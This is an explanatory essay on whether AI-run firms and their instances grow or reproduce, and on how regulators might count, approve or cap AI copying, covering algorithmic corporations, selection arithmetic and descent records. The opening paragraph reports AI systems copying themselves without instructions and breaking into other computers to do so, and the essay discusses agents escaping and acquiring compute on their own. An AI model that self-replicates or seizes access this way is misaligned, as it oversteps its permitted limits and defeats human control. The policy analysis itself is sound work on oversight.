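Müller and colleagues add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have broken into other computers to do so. They accept that this did not result from evolution, but say it could allow an ecosystem to begin. Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. If such agents did escape, Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than the end of civilisation.

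### Copying that nobody approves

Suppose a law requires a person to approve every act of AI reproduction. If adding instances is growth, the law covers only the creation of new firms, so the bookkeeping firm could go from 100 instances to a million without approval.

If every new instance counts as an offspring, the law covers something that firms do all day without human involvement. A firm running 1,000 instances that each last a day would need 1,000 approvals daily. At 30 seconds each, these would take one person more than eight hours. Most would be for identical copies of a template someone had already checked, so the approvals would probably become a formality.

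Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a later letter to *PNAS*, ask regulators to look for a working evolutionary loop. They list five things to assess:

- whether a system can replicate or create instances on its own;
- whether prompts, memories, tools or other features persist and pass to later versions;
- how those features can vary;
- what selects among the variants;
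- what the system can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

The bookkeeping firm meets the first test whenever its lead agent launches a helper, so that test alone would flag many ordinary products. The second test separates forks from fresh launches. Rana and Singh also want developers to keep records of descent for prompts, memories and tools, which would help trace daughter firms and forks. They want developers to stop agents from acquiring cloud computing by themselves, which would also slow a firm that merely grows.

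### Which instances form one agent

Arbel and colleagues argue that a court can penalise the right AI only if it can sort AIs into lasting agents with coherent goals. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty does will not deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

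By this standard, two instances with the same weights can be one agent or two rivals. One might be told to book a traveller on a flight to Istanbul, and the other to book the same traveller on a flight to Copenhagen. They might cooperate because either trip would do, or each might try to spend the money first. Since nobody can reliably read an AI's goals, Arbel and colleagues want the boundaries between agents to emerge from control over property.

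In the proposed A-corps, or algorithmic corporations, an AI manager holds a secret digital key and can give other instances limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. Anything an instance does with those permissions is legally the A-corp's act, and the A-corp's assets pay for any harm. The manager therefore has a strong reason to share wide powers only with AIs that have the same goals. If it chooses badly, the others may spend the money on their own projects and the A-corp may fail.

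Adding instances to an A-corp is growth under this scheme. A copy would need assets to form its own A-corp, and any assets it received from the original would leave the original with less. Arbel and colleagues also expect registration and capital costs to discourage anyone from creating a separate A-corp for every instance.

The proposed public register would list each A-corp's owner, keys and permissions. It would show who must pay for harm, but not whose template a new A-corp started from. One A-corp could also contain several self-governing businesses. The register would give regulators a clear count of legal entities, but they would need records of descent to count offspring.

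### Failure with and without offspring

When badly organised A-corps fail, better organised ones remain, as quartz remains when feldspar weathers away. This is not, by itself, selection with offspring, and whether the survivors produce daughter firms makes a large difference to the result.

Suppose a market always has 100 A-corps, half of them well organised at the start. Each year 10% of the well-organised ones and 50% of the others fail, and new A-corps replace them. If people start the new ones without learning from the old, so that half of the new ones are always well organised, the well-organised share of the market levels off at about 83%. At that point, about 8.3 A-corps of each kind fail each year on average, and the same number of each kind replace them.

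If the replacements are daughters of the survivors and inherit their organisation, the ratio of well-organised A-corps to the others grows by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 every year. The well-organised share passes 83% in the third year and reaches about 99.7% after ten.

Besides relying on failure, Arbel and colleagues expect users to discover which models make good managers, developers to build better ones, and AIs to learn from one another's mistakes. All of this could make new A-corps better without any A-corp having offspring. Their argument that A-corps will come to act as coherent agents can therefore hold without reproduction, but it gives no reason to expect the cumulative evolution that the *PNAS* paper warns about.

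Some closures might also be breeding by owners rather than blind selection. Arbel and colleagues note that an owner may take the money out of an A-corp and close it if its AI pursues aims the owner dislikes.

### Influence without reproduction

An AI system that never reproduces can still affect evolution. The biologist Paul Rainey studies how things that once reproduced separately become parts of a new reproducing whole, as the ancestors of mitochondria did. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, asks whether humans and AI could combine in this way, and describes three routes:

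- AI systems persist and shape human life without reproducing.
- AI systems form reproducing lineages of their own, which then become partners of humans.
- Children inherit AI systems derived from their parents' systems, so that each human and AI pair has parents and offspring.

Rainey calls the first route "persistence without descent" and says today's language models broadly fit it. Developers retrain them and keep the improvements. The models also influence how people communicate and make decisions. That influence could change which people do well, and so affect human evolution, even though the models have no offspring. A single AI-run firm that grew to dominate an economy could have the same kind of influence.

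An AI-run firm that grows without reproducing could also compete with people for resources. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert resources that humans need to survive. But a single firm with ten million instances uses as much electricity as a thousand similar firms with ten thousand each. Showing that a firm has grown rather than reproduced may weaken the case that it will evolve selfish traits, but its size could still cause harm.

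Businesses could also move beyond the first route. Rainey observes that they vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. If AI systems came to hold a company's routines and knowledge in a form that others could copy, those systems could be moved to a new setting, recruit new staff and produce a "descendant organisation". Competition might then favour the businesses that did this most reliably, and those businesses might keep the employees who complied best with the AI's routines. Rainey calls the analysis speculative, but the change it describes, one business giving rise to others that resemble it, is definite enough to look for.

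### What to count and what to limit

*Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) discusses rules for copying, inheritance and access to resources, and a rule for one of these may not affect the others. The table shows what follows from each answer about AI-run firms. A regulator may need to use more than one row, since a firm can found daughter firms while its AI instances fork.

| Answer | What to count | Limit that would bind | Change to watch for |
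|---|---|---|---|
| The firm grows | Firms, and the instances and computing power each one uses | A cap on instances or computing power per firm | A branch gains its own money, and the head office can no longer close it |
| The firm reproduces | Daughter firms, and whose template each one started from | Human approval for each new firm | An agent gains the money and authority to found firms without a person |
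| The instances reproduce | Forked copies, and which instance each one came from | A cap on forked copies, or regular restarts from a checked template | Some lines of forks keep a distinctive habit and are forked more often because of it |
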